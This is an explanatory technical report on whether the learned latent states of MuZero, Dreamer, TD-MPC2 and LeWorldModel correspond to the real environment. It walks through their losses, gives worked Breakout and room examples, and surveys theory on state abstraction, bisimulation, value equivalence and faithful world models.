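# Do the latent states of MuZero, Dreamer and similar agents match the real environment?

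## How MuZero and Dreamer learn a model and plan with it

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment, which predicts what will follow from an action. It uses those predictions to choose its next move or to practise without acting in the real environment. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, and Dreamer, whose third version came out in 2023, are well-known agents of this kind. Each compresses what it observes into a vector of numbers, called its latent state, and learns a rule for how that vector changes when the agent acts.

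MuZero reached superhuman play in three board games without being given the rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). But an agent can score highly even if its latent state leaves out much of the environment, or changes in ways the environment never does. How much mismatch is possible depends on what the training penalises, which differs considerably between the two agents.

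### States, actions and values in a game of Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball bouncing into a wall of bricks. The player scores points for each brick the ball hits and loses a life whenever the paddle misses the ball.

The *state* of the game is everything that determines what can happen next: the ball's position and velocity, the paddle's position, the bricks still standing and the lives left. An *observation* is what the agent receives, here an image of the screen. Even in this simple game, a single image doesn't give the full state, because it shows the ball's position but not its velocity. An agent that needs the velocity has to work it out from several images. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions, as a mapping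 from the whole history of observations and actions to probabilities for the next action.

An *action* is a joystick command such as left or right. It moves the game into a new state and yields a *reward*, the points just scored. States, actions, the transition rule, the reward rule, a starting distribution and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal description of such a problem. The *value* of a state under a policy π is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows π:

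$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\dots\right]$$

The *discount* γ makes later rewards count for less. MuZero (on Atari) and DreamerV3 both set γ to 0.997, so a reward a hundred decisions from now counts for about 74% as much as an immediate one.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) makes a distinction that matters throughout. It uses *trajectory* for a sequence of steps in the real environment and *rollout* for a sequence that a model generates.

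### MuZero's three functions

MuZero builds on AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator of each board game. AlphaZero's search used the simulator to find the position after a move, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. MuZero replaces the simulator in all three roles with a learned network.

The network has three parts. The *encoder* h turns observations into a latent state. For Atari, it takes the last 32 colour frames, each 96 by 96 pixels, and the 32 actions that led to them, and returns a 6 by 6 grid with 256 channels, or about 9,200 numbers. The *dynamics function* g takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The *prediction function* f takes a latent state and returns a value and a set of probabilities over actions. Those probabilities are the *policy prior*, the network's estimate of which moves are good before any search.

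$$z_t^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)\qquad (\hat r_t^{\,k},\,z_t^k)=g(z_t^{k-1},a_{t+k-1})\qquad (p_t^k,\,v_t^k)=f(z_t^k)$$

The double index comes from *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023). The lower number is the moment in the real game at which the encoder last received a screen, and the upper number counts the steps the dynamics function has taken since. So $z_{t+5}^0$ and $z_t^5$ are two latent states for the same moment. The encoder computes $z_{t+5}^0$ from the real screen, which makes it an *encoded state*. The dynamics function computes $z_t^5$ from the encoded screen at time $t$ and five actions, which makes it an *unrolled state*. If the gap between the two grows with the number of steps, the model *drifts*. MuZero's dynamics function, $g$, is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always give the same successor.

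### One simulation of the search

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible action sequences and averages the values found along the branches. The root is the encoded state of the current screen, and every other node is an unrolled state. For each branch, meaning an action a at a node z, the search stores a visit count N, a mean value Q and the policy prior's probability P. It runs 50 simulations per move on Atari and 800 on the board games.

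A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest score:

$$\arg\max_a\left[Q(z,a)+P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}\;c\right],\qquad c=1.25+\log\frac{\sum_b N(z,b)+19653}{19652}$$

The first term favours actions that have looked good so far, with Q rescaled to between 0 and 1 across the tree. The second favours actions with a high policy prior that the search has seldom tried. With only 50 simulations, c stays at about 1.25.

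Suppose a Breakout node has had 16 visits, and consider just three actions. *Stay* has 12 visits, a value of 0.5 and a prior of 0.6. *Left* has 3 visits, a value of 0.4 and a prior of 0.2. *Right* has 1 visit, a value of 0.3 and a prior of 0.2. The formula gives 0.73 for *stay*, 0.65 for *left* and 0.80 for *right*. The search selects *right*, although it has the lowest value, because that value is based on only one visit. An action with a prior near zero would get almost no bonus for having few visits. The policy prior therefore largely determines which futures the model has to predict.

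When the walk arrives at an action that the search has not tried from that node, it calls g once to create the new latent state and f once to get that state's value and action probabilities. Then it goes back up the path. For a node at depth k above a new leaf at depth l, it computes

$$G^k=\hat r^{\,k+1}+\gamma\,\hat r^{\,k+2}+\dots+\gamma^{\,l-k-1}\hat r^{\,l}+\gamma^{\,l-k}v^l$$

and averages the result into the Q of the branches it passed. After the last simulation MuZero picks a real action, with probabilities that rise with the visit counts at the root.

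The network predicts every reward and value in this procedure. MuZero uses the real game only at the root of the search tree, where it removes illegal moves. Deeper in the tree, the search can include illegal moves and continue past the point where the game would have ended, so training has to make the predicted values sensible there. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to propose actions that never occur in its data, but the search does not check whether a node represents a position the game could reach.

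### What MuZero's loss leaves out

MuZero plays with this search, stores the games and trains on stretches of them. In each training step it encodes the first moment of a stretch and then applies g five times (K = 5), feeding in the actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up three kinds of error over those steps:

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(r_{t+k},\hat r_t^{\,k})+\ell^{v}(y_{t+k},v_t^k)+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)\Big]+\beta\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

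The reward term compares predicted points with the points scored. (At k = 0 no action has come in yet, so this term does its work from k = 1 on.) The value term compares the predicted value with a target y, which on Atari is ten steps of real rewards plus the search's own value estimate for the position after them:

$$y_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{9}r_{t+10}+\gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$$

The policy term compares the policy prior with π, the share of visits that each action got at the root when MuZero searched from that moment. Training moves the prior toward the search's result, so the next search starts from a better prior. The last term only keeps the network's weights θ small.

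There is no fourth kind of error. No term compares an unrolled state with the encoded state of the same moment, and none compares either of them with an observation. Take $z_t^5$ and $z_{t+5}^0$ again. Training pushes both towards the same value and the same action probabilities, because the targets for that moment are the same. Beyond that, the two vectors may look nothing alike. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this. They write that the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment or allow anyone to reconstruct the observation, and that the agent is free to make up rules of its own, whichever ones give the most accurate plans. (Researchers call a model that gets the values right, whatever else it gets wrong, value-equivalent; and EfficientZero, a later relative of MuZero, adds the missing comparison between unrolled and encoded states.)

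This freedom has limits. In Breakout the right paddle move depends on where the ball will come down, so a latent state that loses track of the ball will soon produce bad values and action probabilities, and the loss will rise. Training therefore encourages the latent state to track the ball, but only indirectly, and only as far as the ball affects points over five steps in positions that MuZero's own play has visited. It is hard to tell from the equations alone how much of the true state the latent state keeps. MuZero does play well with what it keeps, averaging 864 points at Breakout against about 30 for human testers.

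### Dreamer's recurrent state-space model

Dreamer constrains its latent state far more directly than MuZero does. Its world model is a *recurrent state-space model*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this design from an earlier agent called PlaNet through all three versions of Dreamer. The latent state combines a deterministic memory, which a recurrent network updates at every step, with a stochastic part, which the model samples from a probability distribution. Hafner and colleagues write h for the memory, but this report uses m because h denotes MuZero's encoder.

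$$m_t=\mathrm{GRU}(m_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid m_t,o_t)\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid m_t)$$

The memory stores information that a single screen doesn't show, such as the ball's direction. The stochastic part represents what can't be predicted from the past. Even Breakout has some randomness in the benchmark setting that Hafner and colleagues use, because the emulator occasionally repeats the previous action instead of the new one, and no model can predict on which step the paddle will fail to respond.

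The stochastic part has two distributions. The *posterior* q takes the current observation as one of its inputs. The *prior* p takes only the memory, so it must predict the latent state before the screen arrives. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024), among other papers, uses these names. A latent state from the posterior is an encoded state. Sampling repeatedly from the prior, with no new screens, gives unrolled states.

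Training minimises three losses at each step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(o_t\mid m_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid m_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid m_t,z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\,]\big)\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\,q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,]\big)$$

The prediction loss trains a decoder to reconstruct the observation from the latent state, along with predictors for the reward and for c, a flag for whether the episode continues. The dynamics and representation losses both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the posterior with the prior. They differ in where they apply the operator sg, which blocks learning on whatever it encloses. The dynamics loss applies it to the posterior, so training moves the prior towards the posterior and the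 model learns to forecast. The representation loss instead moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent states easier to forecast, and has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight.

Dreamer's training has two constraints that MuZero's lacks: the latent state is trained to reconstruct the screen, and the predicted latent state is trained to match the encoded one. Both leave room for error. The decoder has to reconstruct the whole image, and Breakout's ball is only a few pixels of it. Hafner and colleagues note that where individual pixels matter, pushing too hard for predictable latent states loses fine detail. They therefore stop penalising the divergence once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), which also means that the prior may stay that far off at every step without penalty. The comparison also covers only one step, because the memory behind each prior has taken in the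 real screens up to the previous step. No term in the DreamerV3 loss compares a state fifteen steps into a rollout with what happened fifteen steps later. The economics survey mentions an optional multi-step term for models of this family, called latent overshooting, but it is not among the three losses above.

### Training in imagination

Dreamer trains its policy network, the *actor*, only on rollouts generated by the model, a practice researchers call *imagination*. Each rollout starts from the latent state of a replayed moment. At each step, the actor picks an action, the memory updates, the prior supplies the next stochastic state, and the predictors supply a reward and a continuation flag. The rollout stops after 15 steps, and a second network, the *critic*, estimates the rewards that would follow. Training then adjusts the actor towards actions that led to higher estimated returns.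 The critic also trains on replayed real trajectories, at 0.3 times the weight.

When Dreamer plays, it updates the memory, encodes the new screen and samples an action from the actor, "without lookahead planning", as the paper puts it. It doesn't use the prior. Errors in its forecasts can therefore affect play only through what the actor learned in training. MuZero searches with its dynamics function before every move, so an error in that function can directly cause a bad move. Standard Dreamer is a planner only during training, although people often use the word for both agents.

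Dreamer's performance depends mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations. Hafner and colleagues tested this in an ablation on 14 tasks, where they stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signal from shaping the latent states. MuZero's latent states are shaped only by task signals, so the two agents rest on nearly opposite assumptions about what a latent state is for.

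### TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) built TD-MPC2, another agent that comes up repeatedly in the evidence, for continuous control tasks such as simulated walking and grasping. Like MuZero, it has no decoder. Its loss contains reward and value terms much like MuZero's, plus the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the real next observation. At every step, it samples 512 action sequences three steps long, a few of them from a policy prior, and scores each by its predicted rewards plus a final value. It then shifts its sampling towards the best sequences and repeats the process several times before executing the first action. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2's latent states moved consistently with a pendulum simulator under some constraints and horizons, and suggests the squared-distance term as a possible cause. That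 remains a guess, since the study tested no agent with a decoder for comparison.

*LeWorldModel* (LeWM; Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) also learns without reward. It trains offline on recorded images and actions, and its main loss is the squared error in predicting the next latent state. The encoder could reduce this loss to zero by mapping every image to the same vector, a useless solution called *collapse*. To prevent this, LeWM adds a second loss term that pushes the latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. At run time, the user supplies an image of the goal. LeWM encodes it and searches for the action sequence whose predicted final latent state is closest to the encoded goal, then carries out the first few actions and plans again. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder only to inspect the latent states, and it has no influence on them.

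| Agent | What the model predicts | Observations reconstructed in training? | When the agent uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | No | Tree search before every move; the search also supplies training targets |
| DreamerV3 | Next latent state, observation, reward, end of episode | Yes | Rollouts that train the actor and critic; no search when acting |
| TD-MPC2 | Next latent state, reward, value | No | Short-horizon planning at every step |
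| LeWM | Next latent state | No | Planning towards a goal image |

### Three meanings of "correspond"

The claim that an agent's latent state corresponds to the true state of Breakout could mean any of three things, and one can be true without the others. The true state may be *readable* from the latent state, meaning that the right decoder can recover the ball's position and the surviving bricks. The latent state may *change correctly*, meaning that applying the dynamics function for "left" changes it the way moving left changes the game. Or the agent may *use* the information, moving the paddle based on where the latent state represents the ball to be.

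Researchers test readability with a *probe*, a small predictor trained afterwards to recover a known variable from frozen latent states. Maes and colleagues did this for the position and angle of a block that LeWM pushes. A probe needs a control, because a flexible enough predictor can fit a good deal by itself. A probe on encoded states also doesn't test the dynamics function, because the encoder computes those states directly from the screen. The ball may be readable in $z_t^0$ even if the dynamics function moves it through the paddle by $z_t^3$.

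To test whether the latent changes correctly, researchers roll the model forward under the actions the agent actually took and compare the result with what followed. They can compare the unrolled state with the encoded state, but this is not enough by itself, because a collapsed model that maps every screen to one constant vector has no drift even though its latent contains no information about the ball. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) treats latent rollout consistency and probing as separate measurements. Accurate rollouts do not guarantee good plans either. *world2vec* (2026) re-ran LeWM and found that LeWM's rollout scores did not track its planning success. The paper's proposed explanation is that the rollout scores came from episodes of random actions, while the planner steers into states that are rare in such data, where the predictor can extrapolate poorly.

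To find out whether an agent uses the information in its latent state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the agent's behavior changes. The clearest demonstrations that this is necessary come from other kinds of network. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) used simple linear probes to read many task variables from the latent states of a recurrent puzzle-solver, but deleting the directions the probes found disturbed the output about as much as deleting random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects and found that middle-layer activations influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. Probes could easily read the count from some final-layer activations, but changing those had no effect. An equivalent experiment in Breakout would move the ball in the latent state without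 changing the screen, then check whether the paddle goes to the new position and whether an equally large random change to the latent state would move it just as far.

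## What theory says a latent state must preserve

MuZero's loss only loosely constrains its latent states. Long before MuZero existed, researchers studied when an agent can safely use *state abstraction*, which groups environment states and treats each group as one state. How much the agent can safely merge depends on its task. An agent with one fixed reward can often ignore most of its surroundings, but one that has to reach any goal someone might set needs something close to the full transition rule.

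### Two rooms worth the same

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged the main abstraction rules in a hierarchy, from those that preserve the whole model to those that preserve only the best action. A small example with a discount of 0.9 shows how the levels differ.

An agent in a room can wait or leave. Leaving gives no reward and ends the episode. In room A, waiting gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode. In room B, the first wait gives 0 and the second gives 1. In room C, waiting gives 0.1 and ends the episode. Waiting is always the best action. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 0.9 in room A and 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in room B.

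| Two states may merge if they share | Rooms A and B | Rooms A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next-group probabilities for every action (bisimulation) | No: the first wait pays 0.9 in A and 0 in B | No |
| The value of every action under every policy | No: if the agent waits once and then leaves, it gets 0.9 in A and 0 in B | No |
| The optimal value of every action | Yes: 0.9 for waiting and 0 for leaving | No |
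| The best action | Yes | Yes |

Each rule allows every merger allowed by the stricter rules above it, provided that "every policy" means every policy that acts alike in merged states. The full hierarchy has a fifth rule, just above the last one, that merges states sharing a best action and its value. The top two rules differ if the agent can't leave, because it then has only one policy. The second rule therefore merges A and B, while bisimulation keeps them apart.

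If the agent merges A and B and visits them equally often, its model of the merged room predicts a reward of 0.45 for the first wait, followed by a 50% chance of reaching the wait that pays 1. The predicted value is therefore 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. This value would be correct for any mix of visits, although neither room ever pays 0.45.

Merging states only because they share the same best action is riskier. If a corridor has one door to room A and another to room C, an agent that has merged the two rooms still waits correctly once it is inside either one. But in its model both doors lead to the same place, so planning gives it no reason to choose the door to A.

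Suppose every room also has a lamp that doesn't affect the reward. All four rules allow the agent to forget whether the lamp is on. If a new task gives a reward of 1 for leaving with the lamp on, an agent whose latent state has dropped this information can't recover it by learning a new policy on top, so the encoder has to learn again.

### Bisimulation and approximate mergers

The strictest rule in the table has a formal definition, which Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, restate. A grouping of states is a *bisimulation* if any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group satisfy

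$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(G\mid s_1,a)=P(G\mid s_2,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every group $G$. The states need not lead to the same next state, only to the same next group with the same probability. This is why the lamp can go: lamp-on and lamp-off versions of a room lead to the same groups. When the agent sees only part of the state, the definition applies to histories of observations and actions instead, which is closer to what MuZero's encoder receives.

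Whether two states are bisimilar also depends on the available actions. Huang and colleagues prove that an agent planning over longer skills may be able to merge more states. If the agent in the example could choose only between waiting twice and leaving for good, rooms A and B would be bisimilar, because both would yield a discounted 0.9 over the two steps and then end.

An *MDP homomorphism*, which Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, developed into a general framework, also lets actions change their names. It maps each state $s$ to an abstract state $f_S(s)$ and each action to an abstract action $f_A(s,a)$, such that

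$$\bar r\big(f_S(s),f_A(s,a)\big)=r(s,a),\qquad \bar P\big(\bar s'\mid f_S(s),f_A(s,a)\big)=\sum_{s':\,f_S(s')=\bar s'}P(s'\mid s,a)$$

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives walking as an example. Moving the free leg forward takes a right-leg command when the left foot is planted and a left-leg command when the right foot is planted. A homomorphism can treat the two stances as one state, with a single action for "advance the free leg". The bisimulation above can't merge them, because it only compares the stances under the same leg command.

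Exact matches are rare in practice and may be hard to identify. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that finding an exact abstraction often requires solving for optimal behaviour first, which defeats the purpose. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore studied grouping states that are merely similar, and proved guarantees for four kinds of grouping.

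Rosas gives a bound for approximate bisimulation. The distance between two state–action pairs is the difference in their rewards plus γ times the distance between their next-state distributions. If $\hat V$ is the value function that the agent computes with merged states and $V^*$ is the true optimal one, then

$$\lVert \hat V-V^*\rVert_\infty\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big[\varepsilon_{\text{learn}}+\varepsilon_{\text{abs}}\big]$$

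Here $\varepsilon_{\text{learn}}$ measures how far the agent is from solving the merged problem, and $\varepsilon_{\text{abs}}$ is the largest distance between a state and the one that represents its group. With a discount of 0.9, the factor in front is 10, so an abstraction error of 0.01 can shift a value by at most 0.1. At MuZero's discount of 0.997, the factor is 333, and the same error can shift a value by up to 3.3. By a standard result, acting greedily on values that are off by ε can then lower the expected return by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε at a discount of 0.9.

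The bound can also be very loose. If the agent merges rooms A and B, the reward difference alone makes $\varepsilon_{\text{abs}}$ at least 0.9, so the bound allows a value error of 9, even though no episode's total reward exceeds 1 and the actual error is zero. A small bisimulation distance guarantees that merging two states causes little value error, but a large distance is only weak evidence that merging them will cause a large error.

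### Value equivalence

Abstraction rules concern which states to merge. Value equivalence, which Christopher Grimm and others proposed in 2020, concerns which errors a model may make once it has states. It uses the *Bellman operator*, a one-step calculation that updates an estimate $v$ of how good states are under a policy π:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

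A model is *value-equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if it gives the same Bellman update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets. Fewer models qualify as the sets grow. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment is value-equivalent.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) introduces a less restrictive condition. A model is *properly value-equivalent* for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. The model no longer has to handle functions that aren't the value function of any policy. Many models can satisfy this condition even when the set contains every policy. If the state includes something that never affects value, such as the lamp, a model may give it any dynamics.

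These models can include moves that are impossible in the environment. Grimm and colleagues trained one on a grid of four rooms where the agent can't move diagonally. The model contained many diagonal moves, but its errors balanced out so that the policies kept their correct values. They also proved that if a model is properly value-equivalent for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is optimal in the environment. An agent could therefore plan perfectly in the four-room model despite its diagonal moves.

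The guarantee depends on covering all those policies. A model in which room B gives a reward of 0.9 on the first wait and then ends the episode has the right values for an agent that always waits. For an agent that waits once and then leaves, the model predicts 0.9 in room B, but the agent gets 0. The problem is worse for an agent that always leaves, because any model in which leaving gives no reward is properly value-equivalent for its policy, including one in which waiting gives a reward of -5. An agent planning in that model would never choose to wait, even though waiting is the best action.

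### How a MuZero-like loss bounds the value error

MuZero's loss compares predicted rewards and values with real ones, so it is natural to expect a low loss to bring proper value equivalence. Grimm and colleagues prove a version of this for a loss like MuZero's, with K unrolled steps and value targets that use n real rewards:

$$\lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^{K}v_\pi\rVert_{d_\pi}^2\;\le\;C\cdot\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big[\ell^{\mu}(s_t)\big]$$

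The left side starts from the true values of the agent's policy π and applies the model's Bellman operator K times. If the model is properly value-equivalent for π, the values don't change. The right side is the average loss multiplied by a constant. The subscript $d_\pi$ means that both sides weight states by how often the agent visits them.

The proof first uses the fact that the average squared error on individual samples is never smaller than the squared error between their means. The loss therefore limits how far the model's average rewards and values can be from the real averages at each unrolled step. The triangle inequality then splits the quantity on the left into the error in the learned value function and the mismatch between the predictions obtained from that function using the model and using the environment, both of which the loss controls.

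This derivation simplifies MuZero considerably by leaving out the policy loss, replacing the cross-entropy loss with a squared error, and treating the search's value estimate as if it were the network's own. It also assumes that the largest value error in any state is at most g times the root-mean-square error over visited states. That is a strong assumption when some states are rare. If the only error is in a state that makes up one in a million visits, that error is a thousand times the root-mean-square error.

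The constant C is also large. With MuZero's Atari settings (K = 5, n = 10 and a discount of 0.997), it exceeds 4,700 even in the best case, g = 1. In a random environment, noise in the targets keeps the loss, and therefore the bound, above zero even for a perfect model. The bound explains why training on value errors pushes the model in a useful direction, but it is far too weak to certify a trained model.

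The bound's most important restriction is that it covers only the policy that generated the data, whereas the optimality guarantee requires value equivalence for all deterministic policies. Tree search compares that policy with alternatives, so it relies on the model in cases that the bound doesn't cover. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past versions of the agent's policy and training the model on their values too. This produced a small but significant improvement across 57 Atari games. Tests on unfamiliar behaviour address whether trained MuZero models are value-equivalent for other policies in practice.

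### Faithful models

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* sets a different standard, with no reference to reward. Its definition covers deterministic environments and has two conditions, which must hold once the encoder has received enough observations to work out the state:

$$\hat f(z_t,a_t)=z_{t+1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad z_t=z'_{t'}\;\Rightarrow\;s_t=s'_{t'}$$

The first condition requires that encoding the current state and predicting one step ahead give the same latent state as taking the action in the environment and encoding the result. The second requires that different environment states have different latent states. A model that meets both is *faithful*. A collapsed encoder, which maps different states to the same latent state, can meet the first condition but not the second. An encoder that copies the whole state meets the second even if the dynamics function makes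 mistakes.

A faithful model has to distinguish room A from room B and retain information about the lamp. The definition is meant to let one model serve any task that depends on the state, so the mergers that bisimulation and homomorphisms permit all violate its second condition. An exactly faithful model would still support optimal planning for the lamp task, given the right reward function.

MuZero can meet the value standard but fail this one. If its latent state omits the lamp, every value may still be right, but two different states will share a latent. MuZero may also violate the first condition, strict equality, even if it forecasts the game perfectly. In the notation of the previous section, $z_t^5$ and $z_{t+5}^0$ could contain the same facts about the game in different coordinates, and the value and policy heads could learn to use both. So a difference between the two vectors doesn't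 by itself show that the forecast is wrong. Researchers also have to decode the unrolled state and compare it with the game.

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that a latent state can be sufficient for predicting what the agent will observe and still lack distinctions that affect reward. If rooms A and C look identical, a model trained only to predict images can merge them, even though one gives nine times as much reward. Kim's ideal for partly hidden environments is an exact *belief state*, the probability of each possible state given the whole history, which is enough for both predicting observations and choosing actions. Dreamer's training on images, rewards and continuation flags pushes its latent state towards something like a belief state but doesn't guarantee that it will reach one.

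### When predicting costs is enough to recover the state

Training only on rewards can recover the whole relevant state under some conditions. The clearest proofs concern *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control, a classic engineering problem in which the state changes linearly, the noise follows a bell curve and the cost is quadratic:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t,\qquad c_t=x_t^{\top}Qx_t+u_t^{\top}Ru_t$$

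The controller sees the noisy measurement $y$, not the state $x$, and chooses the control $u$. If it knows the matrices, its best strategy is to keep a running estimate of the state using a Kalman filter and apply a fixed linear rule to that estimate. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that, for problems with a fixed end time, a learner can find such an estimate by predicting costs alone, without reconstructing the measurements. The second part of that work (Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers problems that run indefinitely and includes a method modelled on MuZero.

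The learner first applies random controls and records the measurements and costs. It then fits the total cost over the next several steps as a quadratic function of the recent history. It uses several steps because one step's cost may not depend on every part of the state, but the total over enough steps does. The fitted function contains the square of the map from history to state estimate, and factoring it recovers the map up to a rotation or reflection. That ambiguity remains because, once the coordinates are suitably scaled, the cost depends only on the length of the latent vector, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same cost.

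This ambiguity causes a problem for the MuZero-like method, which learns the dynamics by predicting the cost one step later. The predicted next state may be rotated relative to the encoded one. The cost predicted from it is still right, but applying the dynamics to it again gives the wrong result. Tian and colleagues call this *coordinate misalignment* and fix it by fitting a matrix that aligns predicted latent states with encoded ones. MuZero's loss does not compare the two. Tian and colleagues suggest that predicting costs several steps ahead, as MuZero does, also avoids the problem, but their theorem covers the version that fits the matrix.

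With this fix, the gap between the learned controller's average cost and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the amount of data. The proof requires that the system is stable, that the controls influence every direction of the state, that the measurements reveal every direction, and that every direction eventually affects the cost. The lamp would violate the last condition. Cost prediction needs more data than methods that learn from the measurements, because each step supplies a single number instead of a vector.

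These theorems show that training with a reward-only objective can preserve the state. They don't extend to Atari or Go, where the dynamics aren't linear and much of what is on the screen may not affect the reward.

### Random environments

The definition of a faithful model assumes an action has one outcome. When outcomes are random, a model can give the right value by predicting a state that never occurs. For example, if a coin flip leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, a deterministic model could predict a single latent state worth 5.

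In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, some deterministic latent model gives the correct expected value one step ahead. The state space must have no gaps, outcome probabilities and values must vary continuously, and the encoder must map different states to different latent states. The result supports MuZero's use of a deterministic dynamics function. It also means that an unrolled state in a random environment may not correspond to any real state, even when its value is exactly right.

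Making the model random doesn't automatically solve this, because a MuZero-style loss then penalises the correct model. The loss compares a state $\hat x$ that the model samples with a separately sampled real outcome $x$, and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat x)-V(x))^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}V(\hat x)-\mathbb{E}V(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\,V(\hat x)+\mathrm{Var}\,V(x)$$

For the coin, a perfect random model matches the real outcome half the time and is off by 10 otherwise, so its average loss is 50. The deterministic model that always predicts 5 has a loss of 25. Training therefore favours models with too little randomness.

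The loss also distorts the learned values. When the model samples heads and the real coin lands tails, the loss pulls the value of heads towards that of tails, even if the model is perfect. *λ-models* (2023) had already identified this bias in MuZero's joint training of model and values. To correct the model's loss, Voelcker and colleagues draw several samples from the model and subtract their variance. They recommend learning the values separately. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on simulated humanoid tasks but mattered less on simulated dog tasks. On the dog tasks, random models beat deterministic ones even though the simulator is deterministic. Neither problem affects a deterministic model like MuZero's own.

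In a random environment, matching values can also conflict with matching latent states. Under TD-MPC2's squared-distance term, the best single prediction of a random outcome is the average encoding. Suppose a ball is equally likely to bounce to either side of a post, and the two outcomes have encodings −1 and +1 and are both worth 10. The average encoding is 0, which might represent a ball stuck at the post and have a value of 0, although the expected value is 10. Voelcker and colleagues show that the two targets agree only when value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant.

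### General agents must encode a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from an agent's behaviour and derives what the agent must have learned, whereas the results above start from a model and derive what it must get right. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*.

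If the environment is finite, fully visible and unchanging, and the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, then its policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof recovers this estimate from the agent's choices between two goals. For example, the agent might repeat an action 100 times and bet either that it will lead to a certain state at most 30 times or that it will do so more often. A competent agent picks the likelier bet. Varying the threshold shows where the agent's choice switches, which gives the approximate probability that the action leads to that state. The method needs no access to the agent's network.

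For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an agent that is optimal on goals of depth 101 yields an estimate within 0.07 of the true value. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the bound rises only to 0.10. For a rarer transition, with a probability of 0.01, the bound for the optimal agent is 0.014. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about that transition. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals, even though the agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals.

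The theorem does not cover *myopic* agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent can have a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities. Their main theorem also excludes agents that see only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case.

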